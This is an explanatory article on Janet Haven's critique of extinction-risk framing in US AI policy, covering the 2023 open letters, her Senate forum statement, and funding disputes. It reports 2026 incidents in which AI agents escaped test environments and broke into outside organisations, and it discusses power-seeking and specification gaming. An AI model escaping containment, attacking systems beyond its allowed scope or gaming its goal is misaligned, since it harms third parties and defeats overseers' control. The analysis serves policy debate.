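# Janet Haven's critique of existential-risk framing in AI policy debates

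## Who is Janet Haven, and how did they respond to the 2023 open letters on AI risk?

Janet Haven is the executive director of Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute in the United States that studies the social effects of AI and other data-driven technologies. Since 2023 Haven has argued that AI law should start from rights that people can enforce and from documented harms caused by AI systems already in use, such as false arrests or wrongly denied benefits, and that a focus on extinction scenarios distracts lawmakers from both. Some researchers and organisations instead give priority to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Two open letters brought this dispute to a mass audience in the spring of 2023, and Haven co-wrote a reply to the first.

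Haven came to AI policy through philanthropy. In an interview published in December 2023 by the ACM, a professional society for computer scientists, Haven describes leaving college in the mid-1990s, moving to Central Europe and working in technology start-ups there. In 2002 Haven joined the Information Program of the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's grant-making network, in Budapest, and spent 14 years in philanthropy. The work came to include overseeing worldwide grants on technology, human rights and governance, according to Data & Society's biography, *Janet Haven*. At first the grants helped human rights and good-governance groups use technology for their own ends. As the damage from data-driven systems became more visible, Haven told the ACM, the focus shifted to the need to govern technology itself.

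The scholar danah boyd launched Data & Society in 2014, and Haven joined two years later. From 2022 to 2025 Haven sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US president on AI, and chaired its working group on rights, trust and safety.

Haven calls the institute's method sociotechnical. Its researchers study a technology together with the people and institutions that use it, and do not assume that its technical properties alone predict its effects. Its labour programme, for instance, focuses more on how automated scheduling, monitoring and management affect people who still have their jobs than on whether machines will replace workers. The *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum that December, lists other harms already documented, including racially biased outcomes in medical treatment, arbitrary decisions on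 benefits, and civil rights abuses in policing.

A case from Detroit illustrates such a harm. On 16 February 2023, Porcha Woodruff, a 32-year-old Black woman who was eight months pregnant, was getting two children ready for school when six police officers arrived with a warrant for robbery and carjacking, as Fortune (2023) reported from the lawsuit. Police had run petrol station video through facial recognition software and then put an old file photo of Woodruff into a lineup, where the victim picked it out. Woodruff spent 10 hours in jail, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025), or more than 11, according to Popular Science's *Pregnant woman arrested after facial recognition tech error*. Police admitted they had the wrong suspect. By the ACLU's count, Woodruff was the sixth person to report a false accusation of this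 kind, and all six were Black.

The facial recognition match led to Woodruff's arrest by way of a witness and a warrant, so a sociotechnical researcher would look at the lineup procedure as well as the software's error rate. In August 2025 a federal judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed the suit against the officer who had prepared the warrant, because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The lawyer planned to appeal. Detroit police did change their policy. Michigan Public reports that officers no longer make arrests on facial recognition results alone, or on lineups that come from a facial recognition search. Haven's proposals aim to give people with documented injuries like Woodruff's a right they can enforce.

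### The pause letter

The first of the two open letters, usually called the pause letter, is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023). The institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme large-scale risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. During that time, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The stated worries included machine-made propaganda, lost jobs, and "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace people.

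More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) covered its launch, and 27,565 had by 5 May. Signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of some smaller AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories does not include the chief executive of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, which were among the firms with the most to lose from a pause.

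### Haven and Burrell's reply

Haven answered on 3 April with Jenna Burrell, Data & Society's director of research, in *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023). The short piece does not use the word "extinction". Haven and Burrell object that a handful of private companies can set the direction of AI development for everyone, and they write that "hype and catastrophizing" hide this from view. They grant that some signatories acted out of real concern, but call the letter "a clever bit of rhetoric" because a pause in which the industry assesses its own risks leaves the industry to choose the benchmarks by which society will judge it.

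For a list of present harms, they refer the reader to *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded. The pause letter had cited the Stochastic Parrots paper, which is about the dangers of large language models, and the statement rejects the letter's use of it. The statement attributes the harms to the acts of people and corporations that deploy automated systems. It agrees with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes its objection that "fearmongering and AI hype" drowned these out.

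Haven and Burrell wanted enforceable law instead of a pause, and they suggested starting with the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The Office of Science and Technology Policy had released the document, which has five principles, in October 2022.

- Safe and effective systems: developers test a system before release and monitor it afterwards, and may have to withdraw it or not deploy it at all.
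- Algorithmic discrimination protections: designers and users check for unjustified differences in treatment by race, sex, disability and other protected traits.
- Data privacy: organisations collect only what the context requires, and surveillance tools get extra oversight.
- Notice and explanation: people know when an automated system is in use and why it produced a decision about them.
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: people can opt out where appropriate, and can reach a person able to correct a mistake.

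The Blueprint's principles apply to automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. Police facial recognition clearly qualifies. A model still in training fits less well because its decisions don't yet affect anyone, and the Blueprint would apply to it mostly through its call for testing before release. The pause letter therefore differs from the Blueprint in targeting the training run, rather than the design and use of systems that affect people's lives.

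The Blueprint was also non-binding, as the National Law Review noted at the time. Haven and Burrell argue that its five principles could "radically reshape" the risks that companies pass on to society if lawmakers enact them with real powers of enforcement.

Haven explained the reasons for that condition in the ACM interview eight months later. Voluntary good practice by companies is "absolutely critical", Haven said, but it does not guarantee that anyone is held accountable for harm. Without government enforcement, a company has strong incentives to push the risks of its product onto individuals and society. Economists call this an externality. The seller of a faulty system, for example, keeps the revenue while someone else is jailed because of its error. Government can prohibit certain harms and make causing them more expensive than preventing them. Haven pointed out that Americans already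 expect this for food, transport, energy and housing, and saw no reason to exempt technology companies.

That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it is less clear that the pause letter asked for self-regulation. The letter said that decisions about advanced AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one. It also called for new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, a system of audits and certification, and liability for harm that AI causes, which would move costs back onto the company. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published three days before Haven and Burrell's reply, described discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers as "deeply concerning" too, and said that work on present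 harms and work on future ones did not exclude each other. It also said that the institute's staff had written the letter in consultation with AI experts and the heads of several nonprofits.

Part of the objection still holds. The letter addressed its first request to the laboratories, and it asked them to help write the safety protocols and work with policymakers on the rest. It covers regulators and liability rules in one sentence near the end, without saying who could sue whom over what. Newspapers reported the call for a six-month pause, and a lawmaker who read only that coverage would have missed the sentence. Haven and Burrell were right about the emphasis, but they left out a list of government measures that overlaps with their own demands.

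*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a course paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also gives some evidence of what the signatories wanted. Struckman and Kupiec sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory with a tie to MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke in person with 21 people. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of an actual pause when they signed. They wanted to slow the race between companies, give developers an excuse for caution, get regulators moving, and make the public pay attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

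Most signatories in the study did not share the apocalyptic outlook in parts of the letter. When asked what troubled them, they talked about misinformation, fraud, job losses, concentrated corporate power and the treatment of low-paid content moderators in Kenya. These concerns are close to Data & Society's research agenda. A few signatories, such as the software researcher James Koppel, worried most about extinction. None thought that AI could be left entirely to the free market.

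The sample is small, and people who answer such an email may well differ from those who ignore it, so these proportions can't be generalized to all 27,565 signatories. Still, the interviews support Haven and Burrell on the sincerity of some signatories and are evidence against the idea that signatories generally thought the industry should set standards. They do not settle the complaint about the letter itself, because the text lawmakers had did not include Vardi's private reservations.

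### The extinction statement and Burrell's essay

The second open letter was a single sentence, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of the leading laboratories signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also signed. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives its purpose as opening up discussion and showing that many experts take the most severe risks seriously. It contains no policy proposal, so the complaint about industry benchmarks does not apply to it.

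Burrell (2023) responded to this letter alone, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, published on 6 June. Burrell borrows the idea of the "proximate future" from the researchers Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell. On this view, technologists focus on an imminent future, which distracts everyone from the present and excuses the technologists from responsibility for it. Burrell thinks a frightening future has the same effect as a rosy one. It creates urgency, and nobody can refute it, because "something not-quite-yet realized cannot be disproven". Meanwhile, people stop discussing bias in facial recognition, privacy violations and exploited labour.

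The essay is much more critical of motives than the April reply. Burrell notes that Altman signed shortly after suggesting that European regulation might force OpenAI to leave Europe, and calls the timing "perhaps not a coincidence". Burrell also argues that talk of all-powerful machines draws attention away from the people who stand to grow rich from them.

The point about motives has limits. It may fit Altman, but the list also includes the climate writer Bill McKibben and the cryptographer Martin Hellman, and it is hard to see what either would gain from exaggerating OpenAI's powers. A self-interested warning can also be true. Burrell's own examples suggest that claims about the future can be refuted. The essay cites Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Musk's that self-driving cars would soon replace human drivers, so that readers can compare both with what happened.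 They can do so because a forecast with a rough date can fail. The extinction statement is hard to test more because it gives neither a date nor a probability than because it is about the future.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, answered critics of this sort without naming Burrell or Haven. According to PBS, Hendrycks said society can manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" and start addressing possible catastrophes at the same time.

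Haven does not seem to have published a direct response to the extinction statement. The nearest thing is a short collective text from June 2023 that Haven and Burrell both signed. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), an academic meeting on the social effects of algorithms, issued it. Its signatories name biased algorithms that deny people healthcare and language models that worsen manipulation, and call on policymakers to make full use of the tools that research has already produced. They do not mention extinction or the earlier letters. Some of them also signed those letters, although VentureBeat presented the text as a contrast to both. Andrew Critch, Vincent Conitzer, Roman Yampolskiy and others had signed the pause letter, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed the extinction statement.

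Haven's own remarks came later in the year. In October, Haven and the hosts of a Lawfare podcast, *Talking AI with Data and Society's Janet Haven* (2023), discussed how to weigh existential risk against the immediate downsides of AI. In the ACM interview, Haven worried that a focus on regulation, "particularly through the lens of existential risk", was displacing a wider public conversation about what society should automate at all. A day after that interview appeared, Haven told the Senate forum that hypothetical AI threats are "by definition, unprovable and unfalsifiable", citing Burrell's essay in a footnote.

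## Why does Haven think doomsday scenarios are the wrong basis for AI law?

The forum was one of a series of closed-door sessions on AI that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had led since the autumn. Axios (2023) reported that industry and policymakers hoped the series would help prepare for legislation in 2024. This session was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) gave the first hour to AI's long-term risks and the second to possible solutions. The speakers included a co-founder of Anthropic, OpenAI's head of preparedness and Stuart Russell, according to *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Schumer's office. Haven argued at the session that senators should spend most of their effort on other issues.

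Haven's written argument has roughly these steps:

1. AI policy should rest on evidence, and technological forecasts get less reliable the further ahead they look.
2. There is already evidence that AI systems harm Americans.
3. Doomsday threats are unprovable and unfalsifiable, and no empirical evidence justifies making them lawmakers' main focus.
4. Nuclear policy is no precedent, because its makers had clear evidence of what the weapons do to people and societies.
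5. Laws against present harms would also create the means to find and control new risks.
6. Congress should therefore legislate against present harms now, and should not let doomsday scenarios distract it.

Haven also cited polls to show that most Americans want this order of priorities.

Haven concedes that a doomsday situation is "a risk" and says lawmakers should take it into account as one of many along a spectrum, so the argument is about priority. Haven objects in one place to focusing "exclusively, or even primarily" on hypothetical threats, and in another to giving them "undivided attention". The claim that they shouldn't be the primary focus is the one worth testing, since few people would defend giving them undivided attention.

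### The tools

The argument depends heavily on its fifth step, that laws against present harms also protect people from future ones. If so, a senator who fears extinction loses little by starting with laws against discrimination and wrongly denied benefits. Haven names several tools that such laws would require. These include impact assessments, which are studies of whom a system could hurt and how, and refusal, her term for choosing not to use an AI system or to stop using one.

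The table shows how the tools apply to software that sets home-care hours for disabled people and to a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). The example about chemical weapons data is Haven's, and the others are illustrations.

| Tool | Benefits software | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The agency runs the software on old cases and checks its errors for each group of recipients | The developer checks for dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or hacking |
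| Impact assessment | The agency works out who could lose care, and what would happen to them | The developer has to consider almost anyone, because the model has no single task |
| Transparency | Recipients learn that software cut their hours, and why | The developer discloses its data sources, so that others can spot material on chemical weapons |
| Human fallback | A caseworker can restore the hours | A person approves risky actions before the model takes them |
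| Refusal | The agency does not buy the software, or cancels it | The developer does not release the model, or withdraws it |

All five tools apply in both columns, which supports Haven's argument, but they work better in the first. The agency knows what the software is for and who depends on it, and it can compare the results with caseworkers' decisions. A frontier model has no such basis for comparison, and a test that finds no dangerous ability may have missed one. Refusal is also harder, because an agency can cancel a contract, but nobody can withdraw a model once its developer has released it for anyone to download.

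### Alignment with a bad purpose

The forum's title also included the word "alignment", which technically means making an AI system act as its developers intend. Haven objected that a system can be perfectly aligned with a bad purpose. A government could build one for repression, or a company could build one that raises profits while harming the public, as Haven thinks happened with social media. Better engineering would only make such a system achieve that purpose more reliably. Haven therefore wanted Congress to require developers to consult affected communities from a system's design to its retirement, even where this means putting public input ahead of business interests.

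Yoshua Bengio made much the same point that day. Bengio (2023) wrote in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that even if developers knew how to control AI, people could use it to gain economic, political or military dominance. He proposed several government-funded, non-profit laboratories under democratic oversight, with civil society on their boards.

Haven and Bengio differ over how much the engineering matters. Bengio told the senators that no one yet knew how to make advanced AI reliably follow its developers' intentions. If so, a democratic decision about a system's purpose is not enough, because the system may not pursue that purpose. Technical alignment is insufficient, as Haven argues, but that doesn't mean it can wait. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, called alignment research "key" to reducing existential risk and also asked for guardrails against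 bias and misinformation.

### Are doomsday threats unfalsifiable?

Haven is right that an undated warning, like the extinction statement, is hard to refute. But such a warning depends on more specific claims that people can test, such as whether a model can plan the production of a chemical weapon or whether it stays within the limits its developers set.

Haven relies on such tests elsewhere in the same statement. To show the value of testing, Haven says researchers tested generative AI's ability to "create new poisons and generate novel bioweapons", and so better understood how a model might pose an existential threat. If an experiment can improve our understanding of the threat, then the threat is not unfalsifiable "by definition".

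The experiment was also more modest than Haven described. Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023), in *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, connected several language models into a system that could plan and run laboratory work. They gave it 11 requests to make known controlled drugs and chemical weapons. It offered a procedure in four cases, and the researchers made none of the substances. They mention new poisons and novel bioweapons only when summarizing worries about other models. The result is a reason to worry about misuse, but it is far from evidence about extinction.

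Haven could drop the word "unfalsifiable" and lose little. The argument would then depend on how strong the evidence was in 2023.

### What Haven's sources found

Haven claims that no empirical evidence justifies a primary focus on doomsday scenarios, and cites three works for this in one footnote. The most relevant, Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), examines the evidence that AI systems might come to seek power against their developers' wishes, and it partly supports Haven. Hadshar found no public example of an AI system with misaligned goals seeking power in the real world, and called the case for existential risk "somewhat speculative". Hadshar also interviewed six researchers, all of whom worked on existential risk and none of whom were sceptics. One of them admitted that the evidence was weaker than what people normally use to judge expensive policies.

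But Hadshar's overall verdict was "concerning but inconclusive". The argument for power-seeking is mostly theoretical. An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on and keep its options open, because it can't reach the goal otherwise, and mathematicians have proved versions of this for simplified models of decision-making. A reader of Haven's footnote would not expect Hadshar's conclusion that nobody could confidently rule the risk out, and that this was "cause for serious concern".

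Hadshar also found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which an AI system meets its literal goal but misses what its designers wanted. One example is a healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients because of unequal access to care, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. Haven also cites the study of this algorithm, as evidence of racial bias in medicine. The case is both a documented harm and a small example of the mechanism that worries alignment researchers, which makes it harder to separate present harms from future threats. It also supports Haven's fifth step, since auditors who catch this error gain practice for catching worse ones.

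The second work, Müller and Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), makes a logical objection and does not survey evidence. It says the usual argument for existential risk combines the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control with the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think the word "intelligence" changes its meaning between the two claims. They argue that escaping control takes general intelligence like a person's, only greater, and that a mind of that kind could reconsider a foolish goal and give it up. A system that is merely good at reaching a fixed goal, like a chess program, might never act outside its game. The objection is weaker than it looks, because a mind that can reconsider its goals may still keep them. Müller and Cannon also accept that AI without general intelligence could do "very significant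 damage" if people design or use it badly.

The third is a 2020 essay by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, which a critic's post on the web forum LessWrong, *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence*, reproduces in full. Etzioni thought that talk of AI destroying civilisation distracted people from problems such as discrimination in criminal sentencing and credit scoring, which is very close to Haven's view. However, he also proposed "canaries", early signs that human-level AI was on its way: AI that frames its own learning problems, cars that drive as well as people, AI doctors, and a voice assistant able to hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Evidence can bear on a threat that has observable warning signs, so the essay is hard to reconcile with the word "unfalsifiable".

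At least one of the warning signs in Etzioni's essay, which he called canaries, had begun to appear by the time Haven cited it. Etzioni had told Amazon's Alexa that a trophy was too large for a carry-on bag, and Alexa could not respond sensibly. At the same forum as Haven, Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, pointed out that ChatGPT could hold a conversation, pass many standardised tests and write computer programs. Etzioni expected "ample time" to prepare once the warning signs appeared. The critic replied that preparation might take many years, and compared waiting for the signs to cutting the budget for pandemics until an outbreak begins.

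Haven's comparison with nuclear weapons is stronger. Policymakers' fear of a full-scale nuclear war was also an extrapolation, but from the destruction of two cities. In 2023 the closest equivalents for AI were biased algorithms and laboratory demonstrations, and predicting extinction from those takes a much longer chain of reasoning.

### What others told the forum

Bengio accepted that confidence about dangers no one has reproduced in a laboratory can only go so far, but he still thought the research showed catastrophe to be a distinct possibility. He wanted governments to treat a potentially dangerous system as unsafe until its developer proves otherwise, as they do with new drugs, and to require that proof before full training. Haven wrote that people should not use a system that testing has found to be unsafe. If the tests are inconclusive, Bengio's rule would stop the system, while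 Haven's, as worded, would let it go ahead. Hadshar's verdict on the whole field was "inconclusive", so it matters a lot who has the burden of proof.

Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, went further. Bourgon agreed that the systems of 2023 posed no existential threat, but saw a significant chance that near-future systems would, as they took on longer tasks without human involvement. Bourgon also thought that building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment would most likely lead to human extinction. Haven thinks lawmakers shouldn't base laws on this sort of forecast. Some of Bourgon's proposals are still close to Haven's, including mandatory tests for dangerous abilities and reports to the government. Bourgon warned that a duty to report test results without a duty to run tests would discourage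 testing, and Haven avoids this problem by demanding both. Haven did not ask for Bourgon's other measures, which included licences to develop frontier models, a registry of advanced chips and an international agreement not to build smarter-than-human AI until it is safe.

Hodan Omaar shared Haven's scepticism but worked for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank wary of new AI regulation. Omaar (2023) compared talk of "God-like AI" with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Omaar still thought that policymakers had to deal with the risk, since experts disagreed and nobody could know which side was right. Omaar proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, that would watch for human-level AI and plan a response, with companies taking part voluntarily.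 Ng (2023), an AI investor, likewise complained of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. Doubts about doomsday can therefore lead to very little regulation, so Haven's case for enforceable rights has to rest on the evidence of present harm, which is its best-supported part.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Haven wrote in December 2023 that there was "currently" no evidence to justify a primary focus on doomsday scenarios. The evidence has since changed. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning platform, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Fortune (2026) described it as the first significant autonomous AI hack.

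Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The earliest break-in was in April, and the models had wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that had connected the models to the internet.

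In early August it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic models had also attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (Muncaster, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed two more escapes the same day, according to Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026).

One of the scenarios Haven classed as "thought experiments" was a hyper-powerful machine that finds and attacks weak points in critical infrastructure. The agents of 2026 were much less powerful than that, but they did find and use weak points in real organisations that their testers had not meant to target. Haven's claim about the evidence was fair when she made it. Even 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that prioritises existential risk, had made a mostly theoretical case in 2022. Zershaaneh acknowledged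 this when announcing a replacement that draws on newer empirical evidence. Repeating Haven's claim today without mentioning the incidents would be unfair.

These incidents are far from proving that AI will cause extinction. The Anthropic models were doing hacking exercises and misidentified their environment, which looks more like a dangerous accident than an attempt to gain power. The OpenAI case is more worrying because the agent escaped an environment meant to contain it. In terms of Haven's nuclear comparison, researchers have now seen a small-scale loss of control, but the worst outcome is still an extrapolation.

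The incidents also show a gap in Haven's tools. Testing before release is supposed to catch danger before it reaches the public, but here the tests caused the harm. Hugging Face could not refuse an agent it had never chosen to use, and human fallback came too late to prevent the breach. Safeguards that companies add at release would not have helped either. The Anthropic models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic ran the tests without the monitoring and misuse filters it applies to public versions.

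Lawmakers could close much of this gap without giving up Haven's approach. They could treat any test in which a model might reach outside systems as a use of that model, and require an impact assessment beforehand and a report if something goes wrong. These rules would have to bind government testers as well as companies. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, is narrower. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. The bill names the Hugging Face breach as an example, but according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require reports only of serious incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". A company whose agent broke into another firm during such a test would therefore not have to report it under the bill.

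## Who does Haven think has too much say over AI policy?

In the December 2023 ACM interview, Haven said that technical people and the technology industry were overrepresented in federal policymaking. She called their expertise a critical input, but wanted people from other disciplines and people affected by AI systems to take part too. She also pointed out that the phrase "effectively regulate" is contested. An AI company's chief executive may mean something quite different by it than someone who faces algorithmic discrimination when applying for a mortgage.

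Haven feared that the focus on existential risk was displacing the question of what society should automate. That question matters partly because regulation cannot reach many of AI's effects. Haven borrowed the writer Meredith Broussard's term "technochauvinism" for the mistaken belief that technology is always the answer to a social problem. For example, a law might require a benefits agency to test its software for bias but still leave the agency free to buy software it never needed.

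Concern about extinction does not obviously push aside the question "what should we automate?". Bourgon's proposed international agreement on smarter-than-human AI is one answer to it. But Bourgon asked the question about one future technology, and Haven wants people to ask it about hiring, welfare and schools.

Earlier in 2023, in an article for The Hill, a newspaper that covers Congress, Haven had argued for a wider circle of advisers. She wrote it with Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist and senior policy fellow at Data & Society. Schumer had said that the Senate was "starting from scratch" on AI regulation. *The Senate doesn’t need to start from scratch on AI legislation* (Haven and Friedler, 2023) replied that experts outside the industry had spent years laying the foundations. It cited the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary standard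 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also listed bills on data privacy, algorithmic accountability and workplace surveillance, and a presidential order telling agencies to use their civil rights powers against algorithmic discrimination.

Schumer was wrong about the state of research and policy design, but closer to right about the law, since neither document was binding and Congress had not passed the bills. Friedler had worked on the Blueprint at the White House, so the op-ed partly recommends its co-author's own work. Most of the list concerns discrimination, privacy and surveillance, although it includes a proposed ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. It would have been less useful to a senator worried about frontier models.

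The op-ed criticizes Schumer's framework for its heavy emphasis on competition with China and light emphasis on rights. The op-ed does not mention existential risk.

### The Open Philanthropy dispute

Other critics focused more specifically on the AI safety community's funding. Much of it came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation close to effective altruism. Effective altruists try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many prioritise existential risk. Even *catalogue of politico reports and other cited articles*, a LessWrong post, describes Open Philanthropy as the main funder of both AI safety and effective altruism.

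In his October Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Brendan Bordelon (2023) traced this money to Congress. Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna fund, had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon pays technology specialists to work in government, as a 1970 law allows. Schumer's three chief allies on AI legislation, Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

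Open Philanthropy gave think tanks much larger sums. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology got $97 million in two grants, and the RAND Corporation got more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy also had links to the laboratories. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its senior programme officer for AI policy sat on Anthropic's board, and Moskovitz had personally invested in Anthropic.

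Two researchers told Bordelon that this network was turning lawmakers away from problems with AI systems already in use. Deborah Raji, of the University of California, Berkeley, expected "fundamentally inappropriate" policies to follow, and thought licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the Blueprint, called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction" and asked how likely these outcomes were. Members of the AI safety community had tried to answer that question, for example in Hadshar's review of the evidence, which Haven cited to the Senate that December.

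Bordelon does not quote Haven. Neither the ACM interview nor the op-ed mentions effective altruism or Open Philanthropy, and Haven does not seem to have made the charge against them elsewhere. Raji, Venkatasubramanian and others made it, though it fits with Haven's complaint about industry.

The organisations involved disputed most of it. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said it had no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that many of the people it funds on AI policy do not share its concern about catastrophe. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said the programme pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", although it also said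 candidates need not hold any particular worldview.

Levine also rejected the idea that the leading companies would gain from licensing. He argued that rules for frontier models put costs on companies with vast resources and spare smaller ones that build less dangerous systems. Raji objected that a small company hoping to build a frontier model would face a barrier that OpenAI had already cleared. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger depends on where lawmakers set the threshold and whether they raise it as computing gets cheaper. Altman had asked Congress for licences, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them because the idea "looks like picking winners".

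Bordelon documents the money and placements well but shows less of what they changed, and does not identify a provision of any bill that a fellow wrote. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing. The best evidence of influence concerns a witness, Jeff Alstott of RAND. After he and others testified about existential risk in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney said they had underscored "the fright that exists in my soul". Alstott had also shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff.

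Corporate lobbying was at least as large. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, set Politico's findings alongside the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on federal lobbying in 2022. That sum covers lobbying on all issues, so it is not directly comparable to grants for AI research, but it gives some support to Haven's broader complaint about industry.

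Private money also helped build Haven's own field. Data & Society says her years of grant-making at the Open Society Foundations played a substantial role in shaping the international field of technology and accountability. Paying Senate staff salaries is a more direct form of influence. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that such fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. That rule would be sensible for any foundation, whatever its views on extinction risk.

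Zwetsloot defended the fellowships by arguing that government offices lack the in-house technical staff they need to avoid being "overpowered by corporate lobbying". Haven would presumably welcome that aim, though she wants social scientists and affected communities involved as well as engineers.

### Brian Chen on "AI safety"

Data & Society's policy director, Brian Chen, also criticized effective altruists. A month after Politico's report, he wrote in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023) that AI safety might be better understood as a community than as a concept, an idea he drew from a forthcoming paper. He described the community as well funded, well connected and increasingly able to set the terms of debate. He said its members included "true believers in effective altruism" and accused them of thinking that only they could secure humanity's future.

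Most of the essay is about a different danger. The Biden administration had just issued an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which covered both discrimination and frontier models. Many civil rights advocates were pleased, but Chen thought they should be wary. He compared the order to the Truman administration's promise of a "right to safety" for Black Americans facing mob violence. Chen follows the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who argues that because officials defined the problem as lawless violence, the remedy became better police procedure, and reformers lost the means to challenge lawful violence by the state. Chen argued that activists who accept "AI safety" may similarly end up administering audits and risk assessments while companies go on extracting data and weakening workers.

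This criticism is harder to answer than the one about funding, because it would hold even if every funder were neutral. It is also awkward for Haven, who three weeks later recommended testing and impact assessments to the Senate, the sort of procedures that Chen feared would become the limit of what activists could ask for. She also included refusal, which partly answers the objection, because an audit that can end in cancellation is more than a formality. Audits also uncover problems. Nobody could object to the healthcare algorithm that underrated Black patients' illness until researchers had examined it.

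### The committee Haven sat on

Readers can check both complaints against NAIAC, because its membership and much of the advice it received are public. NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (May 2024) lists 23 members.

| Employer | Members | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 11 | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Credo AI, DataRobot, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Salesforce, SAS, Vera |
| University | 6 | Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Ohio State, Rice, Stanford, UC San Diego |
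| Nonprofit | 4 | AIandYou, Benefits Data Trust, Data & Society, EqualAI |
| Trade association | 1 | BSA, which represents software companies |
| Trade union body | 1 | AFL-CIO Technology Institute |

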